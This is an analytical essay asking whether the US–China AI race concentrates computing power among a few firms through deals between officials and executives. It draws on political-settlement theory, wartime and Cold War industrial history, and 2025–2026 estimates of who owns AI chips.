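# How the US–China AI race concentrates computing power, and the elite bargaining behind it

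## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The claim is that the pressure to stay ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) pushes the United States and China each to gather computing power in fewer hands, through deals among a small number of officials and company heads, and that this weakens competition within each country. The two countries are at the forefront of AI, and American officials and company heads commonly describe the competition between them as a race. A race here means a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other's lead, which can be months of advantage in what AI models can do or a larger stock of computing power. Most writing on the subject asks who will win or whether the contest could end in war, while this claim concerns the rivalry's effects inside each country.

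### Computing power and the people who hold it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Training means adjusting a model using large amounts of data until it performs well, and running means using the trained model to produce answers for users. Both use AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or the Ascend chips of the Chinese company Huawei. Operators connect thousands of these chips in data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts of electricity, not counting cooling.

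A hyperscaler is a company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that owns very large data centres and rents out their computing power. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, and Google is both. OpenAI and Anthropic began without such data centres, so OpenAI turned to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on role-playing games about AI policy, questions whether other start-ups can keep competing without a partner of that size.

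Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer of AI technology, so the rest must choose among forms of "managed dependency". Because of this dependence, "bloc" here means a great power together with the companies and partner states that depend on its chips, cloud services or security.

Consolidation is a rise in the share of a bloc's compute that a few owners, users or officials control. If every owner in a bloc doubled its stock of chips, the bloc's compute would double without any consolidation. Consolidation can also happen without a change in ownership, as when a ministry or a single developer gains priority access to chips that a hyperscaler still owns.

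Computing power is easier to control than algorithms or scientific talent because it depends on physical chips. A published algorithm can spread everywhere at almost no cost, and the American government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Whoever possesses a chip can disconnect other users, and capacity that one user occupies is unavailable to everyone else. Chips can also be counted and their speed and memory measured, while scientific talent is harder to quantify.

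The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated in a few companies. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90 per cent of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs by the estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected. These figures are several years old, but the barriers to entry are slow to change because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that can influence two or three suppliers can therefore influence who gets chips at all. Counting chips has limits, though, because a count doesn't show what their owner is running on them, and a determined state could hide a data centre underground.

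### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety alarm another, whose response leaves the first less safe than before. American controls on chip exports are an example. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, partly out of concern that whoever first built human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. Officials in Beijing could see the same measure as an attempt to hold their country down. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the result as a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to seek leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so pressure there would threaten the supply on which the American lead depends and alarm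 Washington further.

This can happen even if neither side wants domination. It is enough that neither can be sure of the other's intentions or strength, and with AI that uncertainty is great. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI capability, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count. Compute is far easier to count, which probably helps explain why governments watch it so closely as a proxy for capability.

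### Five premises

Set out step by step, the claim about consolidation runs as follows.

1. Each government fears the other's lead in AI.
2. Compute limits who can lead.
3. Each government therefore tries to raise its own bloc's compute and to cut the rival's.
4. The quickest way to raise it runs through the few firms that already hold compute, on terms that officials negotiate with the heads of those firms.
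5. Those terms keep others in the bloc out.

The fear in the first premise is strongest among people who hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. They expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI is used to build the next generation of AI. Once machines do most of the research, they argue, progress will compound and a lead of a few months will widen instead of closing. The leader would then reach superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field) and use it to develop weapons that neutralise a rival's defences at little cost. They therefore think even a small lead justifies almost any sacrifice.

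Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that several of President Trump's advisers reject the idea that human-level AI is close. For David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, winning means that the world runs on American technology. This view still involves fear of a Chinese lead, but it has different consequences, because an official who worries about market share may want to sell chips to China. Rendall and colleagues read the repeated loosening of American chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. The third premise is weaker to the extent that they are right.

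There is a good deal of evidence for the second premise. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months over the thirteen years to 2023, a 350-million-fold increase, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more on ever larger clusters, because the returns were dependable. Sastry and colleagues describe the relation between training compute and a model's basic error as a power law, so each further cut of a given percentage in the error takes the same multiple of compute. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that compute matters for using AI as well as for training it. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a nation's strength depends on both how capable its agents are and how many chips it has to run them on.

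The best objection is that leads do not last. Späth observes that open-source models, which anyone can download, have repeatedly closed the gap to the frontier within months. If that continues, having more compute makes it possible to reach new AI capabilities first and serve more users, but does not give a lasting monopoly on those capabilities. A government might still pay heavily to get there first, but it would have less reason to do so if it rejected the dominance doctrine.

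Time pressure makes the fourth premise plausible. A large data centre costs up to several billion dollars and needs permits and a power supply, and even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets have waited months or years for their chips. A government in a hurry will go to the firms that already have data centres and chips. But it can also subsidise compute for universities and small companies, as some governments do, or issue orders. In October 2023 President Biden required companies with large computing clusters to report them, without needing to bargain, though Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. So the fourth premise needs evidence of actual negotiation, and the fifth needs evidence that the outcome was exclusive.

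### Elite bargains

An elite bargain is an agreement, often informal, about who gets which resources and on what terms, made among the few people or organizations able to block one another. The idea comes from research on how political order survives, much of it about poorer countries, so applying it to the United States and China requires some care.

The economist Mushtaq Khan supplied one of its main ideas. *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* (Khan 2010) argues that the same institutions work so differently from one country to the next because of differences in "holding power", the relative strength of the groups and organisations that contest the distribution of resources. Holding power depends partly on income and wealth. The researcher Tim Kelsall saw a political settlement as an agreement among powerful groups that ends a conflict and gives each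 of them acceptable benefits. Khan disagreed in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements* (2018), arguing that a social order emerges from the interaction of many organisations, possibly thousands, whether or not anyone agreed to it.

"Elite bargain" is closer to Kelsall's usage, and Khan has accepted that work on pacts can provide complementary information, according to Kelsall's rejoinder, *Towards a universal political settlement concept*. But Khan objects that people who strike a deal can cheat on it or drift away from it, and that no outside authority enforces agreements among the most powerful. A document signed by a few leaders may mark a real shift or may prove trivial. The same doubt applies to a joint announcement by a president and a chief executive until it is clear what each could do to the other if the promise lapsed.

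*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast 2006) explains why such bargains shut other people out. In its example, two armed leaders live side by side, and neither dares disarm first because the other might attack. They can still agree to recognise each other's exclusive right to the land, labour and resources each already controls. Peace makes those assets more productive, and the extra income is a rent, a return above what the owner could earn from the next best use. Fighting would destroy the rent, so both have a reason to keep the peace. If more armed groups take a share, the rents shrink, and so does the reason to keep the peace. The same logic applies to merchants. When a leader grants one trader the exclusive right to deal across the border, the profits give the trader a stake in keeping the leader in power.

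In this account, a ruler rewards the coalition's supporters with the rents that restricted entry creates, and would lose the means to reward them by opening the market. North, Wallis and colleagues (2007), in *Limited access orders in the developing world*, state the general condition that stable rents require limits on access and competition.

Something similar could happen with compute. Officials can offer permits, contracts, export licences and light regulation. Company heads can offer chips, capable models and political support. A company has little reason to give something in return for a favour that every firm can get, so both sides have an interest in limiting who benefits. Firms outside the arrangement then face longer queues or higher costs, which may weaken competition even though nobody intended it.

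This extends the theory, and North and colleagues might well object. They class rich countries as "open access orders", where competition itself sustains political stability. Innovators earn rents there too, until rivals erode them, so Nvidia's large profits are not evidence of a closed coalition. American chief executives also don't threaten civil war. For the theory to apply, fear of a foreign rival must make each party unwilling to walk away from the bargain, as fear of violence at home does in the original. North and colleagues also hold that economic and political systems tend to be open together or closed together, which would make a closed AI sector inside an open society unstable. Competitors might force the sector open again, or its privileges might spread into politics.

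### Scale, and the doubt about the race

Compute might well concentrate even if China had no AI industry. Developing a large model costs a great deal before it earns anything, while each additional query costs little, so the average cost per user falls as users multiply. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, attributes the dominance of a few companies to these economies of scale and to rising training costs. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) extends the argument with a formal model in which monopoly arises from the production technology itself. In that model, the market tips towards natural monopoly when the ratio η/μ_D exceeds a critical value. Roughly, η stands for how strongly a firm's data feeds back into the quality of its AI model, and μ_D for how fast that data loses its value. This result concerns the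 market for AI models, so it applies to compute only to the extent that the winners in that market also end up with the chips.

If economies of scale alone explain the concentration of computing power, the largest owners' share should rise wherever fixed costs are high, whatever governments do, and should have been rising before relations with China worsened. If rivalry also contributes, their share should jump after particular official decisions, on terms that comparable competitors could not get. The two could also work together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a prevailing view in both American parties that no regulation should hamper the country's ability to outcompete China. Rivalry might then matter mainly because it prevents regulation that would otherwise limit the concentration caused by economies of scale.

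The other main challenge is about whether there is a race at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race and, at least in public, no conduct suggesting that China is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) had already denied that there was a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable people at most cognitive tasks. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. These sources are not independent, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's co-authors and Transformer's article is based on research done jointly with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

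Späth takes the opposite view of the two superpowers, arguing that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for them. Evidence that would settle the matter is hard to find because policy deliberation in Beijing is opaque. Scholars have to infer intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules, so official silence about a race is weak evidence that there is none.

Much of this disagreement is about a race to superintelligence, but the claim about consolidation doesn't depend on that goal. If Chinese officials expand their chip supply because they fear what an American lead would allow, they are racing in the sense given at the outset. A mistaken fear can also shape policy as much as a sound one, and Rendall and colleagues warn that the American story could push China into the race it describes. The sceptics still raise two difficulties. If the fear exists mainly in Washington,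 the claim would hold for only one bloc. And if companies that already held the compute did much to spread the fear, as Transformer argues, then some of the causation runs from concentration to rivalry.

### Four questions for each case

Gains in computing power have to be measured as a share of the bloc's compute, or as a right to use it, because almost every large owner has been adding chips.

Official statements that mention China are poor evidence that the rivalry caused the concentration of computing power. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Better evidence would be a decision that economies of scale do not explain and that officials would have made differently, or later, without a Chinese competitor.

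A claim of elite bargaining has to identify who traded what with whom. A bargain requires at least two parties, each with something the other needs and some ability to refuse. A subsidy open to all applicants is not a bargain, and neither is an order that companies simply obey.

Did others in the bloc lose access? They might be smaller developers, universities or partner governments, and they might face a ban, a higher price or a longer wait. A worldwide chip shortage counts only if the terms of the deal decided who went without. A bargain that brings new suppliers into the market is evidence against the fifth premise, even if only a few people negotiated it.

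## What earlier arms races did to the number of firms

The outcome of the AI rivalry is unknown, but the effects of earlier arms races on American industry are on record. The United States mobilised against Germany and Japan in the Second World War and then competed with the Soviet Union for four decades. If rivalry between states concentrates industry, the largest companies should have gained a bigger share of contracts and factories while the pressure was high, and the trend should have slowed when the pressure fell. The war is an imperfect comparison with a peacetime race, because wars bring far more spending and give officials powers over companies that they normally lack, but it is a well-documented case of officials and executives sharing out scarce industrial inputs in a hurry.

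### Contracts, executives and metal in the Second World War

At the start of rearmament the army and navy bought mostly from large companies. Between June and December 1940 they placed more than $11 billion of prime contracts (contracts made directly with the government). Twenty firms received 60 per cent of this, and 100 firms 86.4 per cent. *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020), a post on the blog Acquisition Talk, reproduces the official historians' explanation. They wrote that investigators had sharply reminded procurement officers of their individual responsibility for the contracts they placed, and that a few large companies seemed likelier to finish on time than many small ones.

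People at the time disagreed about whether military contracts had to go to so few firms. TIME reported federal figures for the year to May 1941, in which six companies held 31.3 per cent of army and navy supply contracts and another fifty held 43 per cent. The magazine's explanation was that few American companies yet knew how to make munitions. Acquisition Talk's *Is small business hurt by industrial mobilization* (2020) quotes a wartime report with a similar count, in which 56 of the country's 184,230 manufacturing establishments had over 75 per cent of the contracts. The report blamed the administrators of the war programmes, whom it described as "drawn almost exclusively from the ranks of big business".

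Many of those administrators were on loan from companies that went on paying them, while the government added a nominal dollar a year. Christopher Tassava, in a history of the American war economy, writes that the mobilisation agencies of 1939 to 1941 achieved little because they mixed executives, who still put profits and market position first, with reforming civil servants who wanted the state to lead. In January 1942 President Roosevelt set up a stronger agency, the War Production Board, under Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears Roebuck. But according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history from 1946, the Board delegated all purchasing to the armed services, the Maritime Commission (which bought merchant ships) and other agencies, so executives on loan did not place most of the contracts. Military buyers' caution therefore probably explains more of the early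 concentration than executives' loyalties do.

Executives had more influence in oil. In May 1941 Roosevelt made the interior secretary, Harold Ickes, coordinator of petroleum supplies. Ickes chose his deputy and other officers from the oil industry and set up a national industry council with district committees. Under an agreement with the Justice Department, which enforced the antitrust laws, he used these groups to plan and carry out programmes. In peacetime, competitors who planned output together would have risked prosecution.

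After the United States entered the war, the government shelved antitrust cases more widely. In March 1942 Roosevelt approved an arrangement for the Justice Department to postpone cases that the armed services thought would slow production. Large companies gained protection from prosecution and the government gained output, which comes close to an elite bargain. The arrangement also alarmed defenders of small business, including Senator Joseph O'Mahoney. *World War II and the “Crisis” of Small Business* reports that he feared the concentration of defence contracts would tie big business to big government. In June 1942 Congress created the Smaller War Plants Corporation, a federal agency that lent money to small manufacturers and looked for contracts for them.

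The U.S. armed services had ordered more than industry could make. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out. The War Production Board responded with the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered steel, copper and aluminium and took full effect in July 1943. Every quarter, the Board divided the supply among fourteen agencies, including the War and Navy Departments and an office for civilian goods (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Each agency divided its share among its prime contractors, who passed metal on to their subcontractors.

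Under the plan, a manufacturer's access to metal came to depend largely on having a contract or supplying a company that had one. Large companies held most of the contracts, so the plan favoured them without naming them. An official who allocated AI chips each quarter could concentrate computing power in the same way.

### How far the war concentrated industry

According to TIME's 1946 summary of that year's Smaller War Plants Corporation report, *Economic Concentration and World War II*, the 250 largest corporations operated $38.5 billion of manufacturing facilities in 1944, two-thirds of the national total. That included $8.9 billion of usable plants that the government had paid for and the companies had options to buy. *World War II prime defence contractors* (Kaen 2011) puts the total value of contracts from 1940 to 1944 at $175 billion, with two-thirds going to 100 companies and 20 per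 cent to five.

Large employers also grew faster than the rest. According to the CIO's *How Big Is Big Business* (1947), a pamphlet from a trade-union federation hostile to monopoly, firms with more than 10,000 workers increased their share of manufacturing jobs from 13 per cent in 1939 to 31 per cent in 1944. Some of that rise came from the wartime growth of industries such as steel and shipbuilding, where big plants were already common. But the pamphlet also reports that large plants gained share within single industries. Plants with more than 500 workers went from 57 to 65 per cent of employment in iron and steel, and from 74 to 93 per cent in transport equipment.

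Bigger factories do not always mean fewer competitors, and the aircraft industry shows the difference. Aircraft were the largest part of the war economy, at $45 billion out of $183 billion. Reichardt (1975), in *Industrial Concentration and World War II*, measured concentration among aircraft makers with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' shares:

H = P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²

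Here Pᵢ is the share of sales or assets held by firm i. Ten equal firms give 0.10 and five equal firms give 0.20, so a higher number means a more concentrated industry. Reichardt found that wartime buying had not made the industry more concentrated. Sales were spread more evenly in 1947 than in 1943. Orders for aircraft grew so fast that many companies could expand at once.

Kaen looked for favouritism by comparing the share prices of prime contractors with those of other companies in the same industries from 1938 to 1950. If the government had given the contractors unusually good terms, their shares should have done better, but Kaen found little evidence that they did. This is good evidence that prime contractors didn't make exceptional profits, but it doesn't settle whether their industries became more concentrated, because a company can take over much of a market while earning ordinary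 returns.

The explanation that only large companies could do the work is also doubtful. The Smaller War Plants Corporation's *Sixteenth Progress Report* (1945) shows that small plants' share of prime contracts rose between the period before 1944 and late that year, from 13 to 22 per cent for the army and from 8 to 24 per cent for the navy. The increases followed a new working agreement between the army and the Corporation, and the navy secretary's instruction to his bureaus to use small plants. Since the navy tripled the share in about a year, it had probably been passing over capable suppliers. The Corporation had an interest in showing that small plants were useful and neglected, but its account of one order is specific. In November 1944 the army suddenly needed many more medium-sized shells, and within ten working days the Corporation nominated 237 small plants. By January the army had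 scheduled three-quarters of the value for 75 large plants, 55 of them in areas already short of workers.

Over the whole war, the top 100 companies received 67.2 per cent of contracts worth $50,000 or more, according to an official figure later reported by TIME, compared with 86.4 per cent in late 1940. Orders probably outgrew what the first companies could make. In shipbuilding, the government also paid for new competitors. The Maritime Commission funded newcomers willing to use mass production, including Henry J. Kaiser, an industrialist who had never built ships. The yards under its supervision built 5,777 merchant ships between 1939 and 1945. Tassava treats shipbuilding as a counterexample to the Manhattan Project, the secret atomic-bomb programme that some writers now propose as a model for AI, and calls that project an anomaly in the war economy.

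Peace reversed some of the concentration. During the war 530,000 small businesses disappeared, but by 1946 the Commerce Department was reporting a net gain of 400,000 firms in two years. TIME noted that the disposal of surplus government plants had also reduced concentration in some industries, notably aluminium. Before the war, Alcoa made all of the country's primary aluminium. Afterwards, Kaiser and Reynolds Metals bought or leased plants that the government had financed, and became substantial competitors to Alcoa.

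### The "Last Supper" and the end of the Cold War

The number of American weapons makers fell most after the race with the Soviet Union ended. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, told the heads of the main defence companies at a Pentagon dinner that the budget could no longer support them all. Norman Augustine, who ran the aerospace company Martin Marietta, called the dinner the "Last Supper". The Pentagon also agreed to reimburse part of the cost of combining companies where it expected savings. Martin Marietta merged with Lockheed in 1995, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

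This was a fairly pure elite bargain. A few officials offered approval and money, and a few company heads offered to close plants the government no longer wanted to pay for. But the US no longer had a Soviet rival to fear, so pressure from a race can't have produced the bargain.

According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s. Those five are Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The figure slightly exaggerates the decline, since the same report lists other prime contractors for particular weapons, such as Huntington Ingalls for surface ships. Counts by weapon type are more informative. In 1990 the United States had thirteen suppliers of tactical missiles and eight makers of fixed-wing military aircraft. By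 1998 it had three of each, and it still had three of each in 2020. The number of surface shipbuilders fell from eight in 1990 to five in 1998 and two in 2020.

The Department itself says that companies merge more when budgets shrink. Mergers and acquisitions averaged $10–11 billion a year during downturns in American defence spending, compared with $4.5 billion during the nine years of growth after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Long gaps between major weapons programmes also push companies to merge, because a company that loses one competition may be unable to keep its designers employed until the next. Cheap credit makes takeovers easier too.

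The Cold War gives some support to this explanation, because the largest contractors received a higher share of defence contracts when the total was smaller. During the Korean War build-up, the 100 largest received 61.5 per cent of $29.7 billion in annual contracts. In fiscal year 1960, according to the official list *100 Companies and Their Subsidiary Corporations*, they received 73.4 per cent of a total that works out at about $21 billion. The comparison is rough, because the armed services were also moving from tanks and ammunition towards missiles, which fewer companies could build.

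While the Cold War arms race lasted, several companies competed to build most kinds of weapon. The race may have made the later mergers more likely by leaving dozens of companies dependent on a single customer, with few other buyers when that customer spent less.

### Chips, second suppliers and the AT&T settlement

Cold War buying also helped create the chip industry that AI now depends on. In the early 1960s, integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one piece of silicon, were too expensive for most commercial customers. The air force bought them from Texas Instruments for the Minuteman II missile, and NASA bought them from Fairchild Semiconductor for the Apollo guidance computer. Fairchild was founded only in 1957, and neither company had dominated the older vacuum tube business. Military and space buyers cared more about weight and reliability than price, so their orders paid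 for the early production runs in which the companies learned to make chips cheaply.

The armed services also did not want to depend on a component that only one company could make, so they commonly required a second supplier. A company with a new chip then had to share its design with a competitor before it could win a large order. Fear of a foreign rival was a reason to want more companies, since a fire or a strike at a single factory could delay a missile programme. It is hard to say how much the requirement contributed by itself, because young chip companies had other advantages. One was cheap access to the patents of AT&T, the telephone company, and economists have measured the effect of that access.

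AT&T was by far the largest private corporation in the world in the 1950s. It controlled 98 per cent of the facilities for long-distance calls, and its operating companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had invented the transistor. In January 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies.

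The Defense Department resisted the antitrust lawsuit against AT&T because it relied on Bell Laboratories for military research. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes the negotiations. In early 1952 AT&T obtained a freeze of the lawsuit, with the Department's support, on the ground that the Korean War effort needed the company. After Eisenhower became president, the attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 the company offered to license its patents. The defense secretary wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In early 1954 AT&T's shares rose about 11 per cent more than market movements would predict, which suggests that investors thought the company was getting a good deal.

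The settlement of January 1956 left AT&T intact. In return, the company had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents, and more than half of them were mainly useful outside telephony.

Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting later patents that cited Bell's, since an inventor who builds on a patent has to cite it. They matched 4,533 older Bell patents with 70,180 patents of other owners from the same year and technical class, with as many citations up to 1949. Citations of the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Over the next five years, other companies' citations of Bell patents pulled ahead, rising by 17 per cent. Most of the gain came from start-ups and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32 per cent, compared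 with about 6 per cent for large, old companies. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the antitrust suit with allowing the independent semiconductor industry "to really get started".

They found no such increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. AT&T's operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric hadn't made, so competitors could use the patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. Telecommunications patenting by outside companies rose after the government broke up AT&T in 1984.

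The Cold War therefore did little to open the market to newcomers. The licences came from an antitrust suit against AT&T, and military pressure preserved the monopoly that the suit was meant to end. The Pentagon may have helped newcomers indirectly, since free patent licences were among the concessions AT&T made to avoid a break-up.

### When rivalry closed an industry and when it opened one

Rivalry concentrated American industry most when officials needed weapons within months and nobody was responsible for finding new suppliers. Military buyers then went to companies with factories already running, and rationing based on contracts strengthened the companies they chose. The effect was weaker when officials had to look further for suppliers, as the navy did in 1944.

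Money affected the number of firms as much as time did. When orders grew quickly, several companies could expand, especially where the government paid for newcomers' factories or later sold them its own plants. Falling budgets pushed companies to merge. If AI follows the same pattern, a collapse in spending could concentrate computing power more than the race before it.

Newcomers also needed a way to reach customers without going through the dominant company. Young chipmakers could use Bell's patents freely because AT&T had to stay out of their business, but telephone makers had to sell to AT&T itself. Many small AI developers are more like the telephone makers. They can download an open-source model for free, but they still have to rent computing power, and a hyperscaler such as Google sells models that compete with theirs.

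## The American data-centre build-out: who owns the computing power and why

Google is the world's largest owner of AI chips, and it also rents computing power to competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google's chips had the computing power of about 5 million Nvidia H100 processors, a quarter of the world total. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned over 70 per cent, and all Chinese companies together just over 5 per cent. Epoch AI, a research institute, bases these estimates on sales figures, company accounts and analysts' reports.

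According to Epoch AI, the five American companies' share of the world's compute rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. Some of this rise may come from China's exclusion rather than any shift inside the American bloc, because the Chinese share was falling. If Chinese companies had owned 15 per cent of the world's compute in early 2024, the five companies' share of the rest would have barely changed, from 74 per cent then to 75 per cent at the end of 2025. If the Chinese share had been 10 per cent, the five would have gone from 70 to 75 per cent of the rest.

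### Owners and developers compared

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives rounded figures for each owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading American developers, covering all the chips they use, owned or rented.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents |
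|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | OpenAI | 1.74 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | Google DeepMind | 1.58 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | Anthropic | 1.19 |
| Meta | 2.25 | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 |

The world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Chinese companies owned about 1 million. The other 19 million can stand for the American bloc, although some of the smaller owners may lie outside it. The four largest owners held 13.25 million of that, or 70 per cent. The five largest shares give the main part of the Herfindahl index:

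0.263² + 0.184² + 0.132² + 0.118² + 0.053² ≈ 0.14

None of the remaining owners is bigger than Oracle, so they can add about 0.01 at most. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 0.18 (1,800 on their percentage-based scale). Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates 0.141 for cloud computing and 0.81 for the advanced packaging of AI chips, where one company does close to 90 per cent of the work.

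The result depends on how one defines the market. A developer that wants hundreds of thousands of chips under one contract has few sellers to choose from, and the index for the five hyperscalers alone is 0.24.

The four largest developers used about 5.5 million H100-equivalents. Some chips sold by December 2025 were not yet running, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Excluding China's 5 per cent, the four developers used between 36 and 48 per cent of the operating total, well below the 70 per cent held by the four largest owners. Among the five developers, the concentration index is 0.22, close to the 0.20 for five equal companies. It is unclear which of them was ahead, because the estimate for Google DeepMind ranges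 from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic still rent nearly all their hardware, yet they are among the three largest users, and neither depends on a single owner any more. Besides Microsoft, OpenAI now rents from Oracle, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave, and in 2026 it agreed to take over the whole of Colossus 1, its competitor xAI's data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so a company without its own data centres can gain ground on one as rich as Google.

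This competition may not extend much beyond the top five. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of a roughly 30 per cent rise in chip rental prices in 2026, which smaller developers and universities also have to pay. Companies rented the chips through commercial contracts, and no official decided who went without. If Anthropic and OpenAI together had 20 per cent of the world's compute and their share of it kept growing by a third each year, they would use about 80 per cent within five years. The analyst Carmi Levy told Network World that the hyperscalers' size also lets them influence prices and terms for customers who have no alternative.

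### How far ahead of China

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply a similar ratio, since the five hyperscalers alone own about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours also estimates that the American chip industry produces about 50 times as much computing power a year as China's. This ratio is higher because a large part of China's computing power comes from American chips.

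The ratio of American to Chinese computing power could also be six or seven to one, counting the compute that Chinese companies use instead of what they own. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China owns 1 million H100-equivalents and the United States owns 16 million, and Chinese companies rent 1.25 million of the American ones, then China can use 2.25 million and the United States 14.75 million, a ratio of about 6.6. This ratio is less certain than the ownership ratio because the true amount of renting is uncertain.

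By the ownership measure, Google alone has about five times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have more than twice as much. With leads this large, a wish to stay ahead of China cannot easily explain why each of them keeps buying at this pace, unless one accepts the dominance doctrine's view that no lead is large enough. The companies' own motives look more like ordinary competition with one another. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted in *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (Day and Bang, 2026), said that the four see the supply of AI compute as a "winner-take-all or winner-takes-most" market, in which none is willing to lose.

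### What the companies are spending

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian report from November 2026, puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. The total is $745 billion, up from the $650 billion the four companies had forecast in February. Bloomberg expected 21 of the largest American carmakers, railways, defence contractors and other firms, including Exxon and Walmart, to spend a combined $180 billion. Not all capital spending goes to AI, and Amazon's figure also includes warehouses.

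The larger totals in the news are for commitments, meaning contracts the companies have signed but not yet paid for. In October 2026 Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion for the same four companies and Oracle. IT之家's *AI 基建掀起军备竞赛*, a Chinese report on the count, divides it into $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, including equipment, energy and construction. Some of the leases run for 30 years. The count also includes Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon, but excludes existing leases and debt.

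Other totals cover different companies. Bloomberg counted about $2.4 trillion in July, excluding Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. The Wall Street Journal counted about $3 trillion across nine companies, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* on the Greek site Newsbeast. Morgan Stanley also found roughly $3 trillion, for seven companies including the chip designer Nvidia. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) notes that this comes on top of $770 billion of debts and leases already on their balance sheets. Adding commitments to yearly capital spending would count some money twice, because many commitments become capital spending once the equipment arrives.

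### Economies of scale

Few companies can spend this much, and their scale gets them more computing power per dollar. Hyperscalers pay Nvidia lower prices than the average customer, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* adjusts its ownership estimates for this. A company that needs enough chips can also design its own, because it can spread the fixed cost of the design over all of them. Google's own processors, called TPUs, account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

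Large owners can also spread their chips over several businesses. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, and the rest supports Google DeepMind and services such as search. Outside analysts estimate that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI compute to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. A start-up with a single product cannot shift its chips to another business when demand for that product falls.

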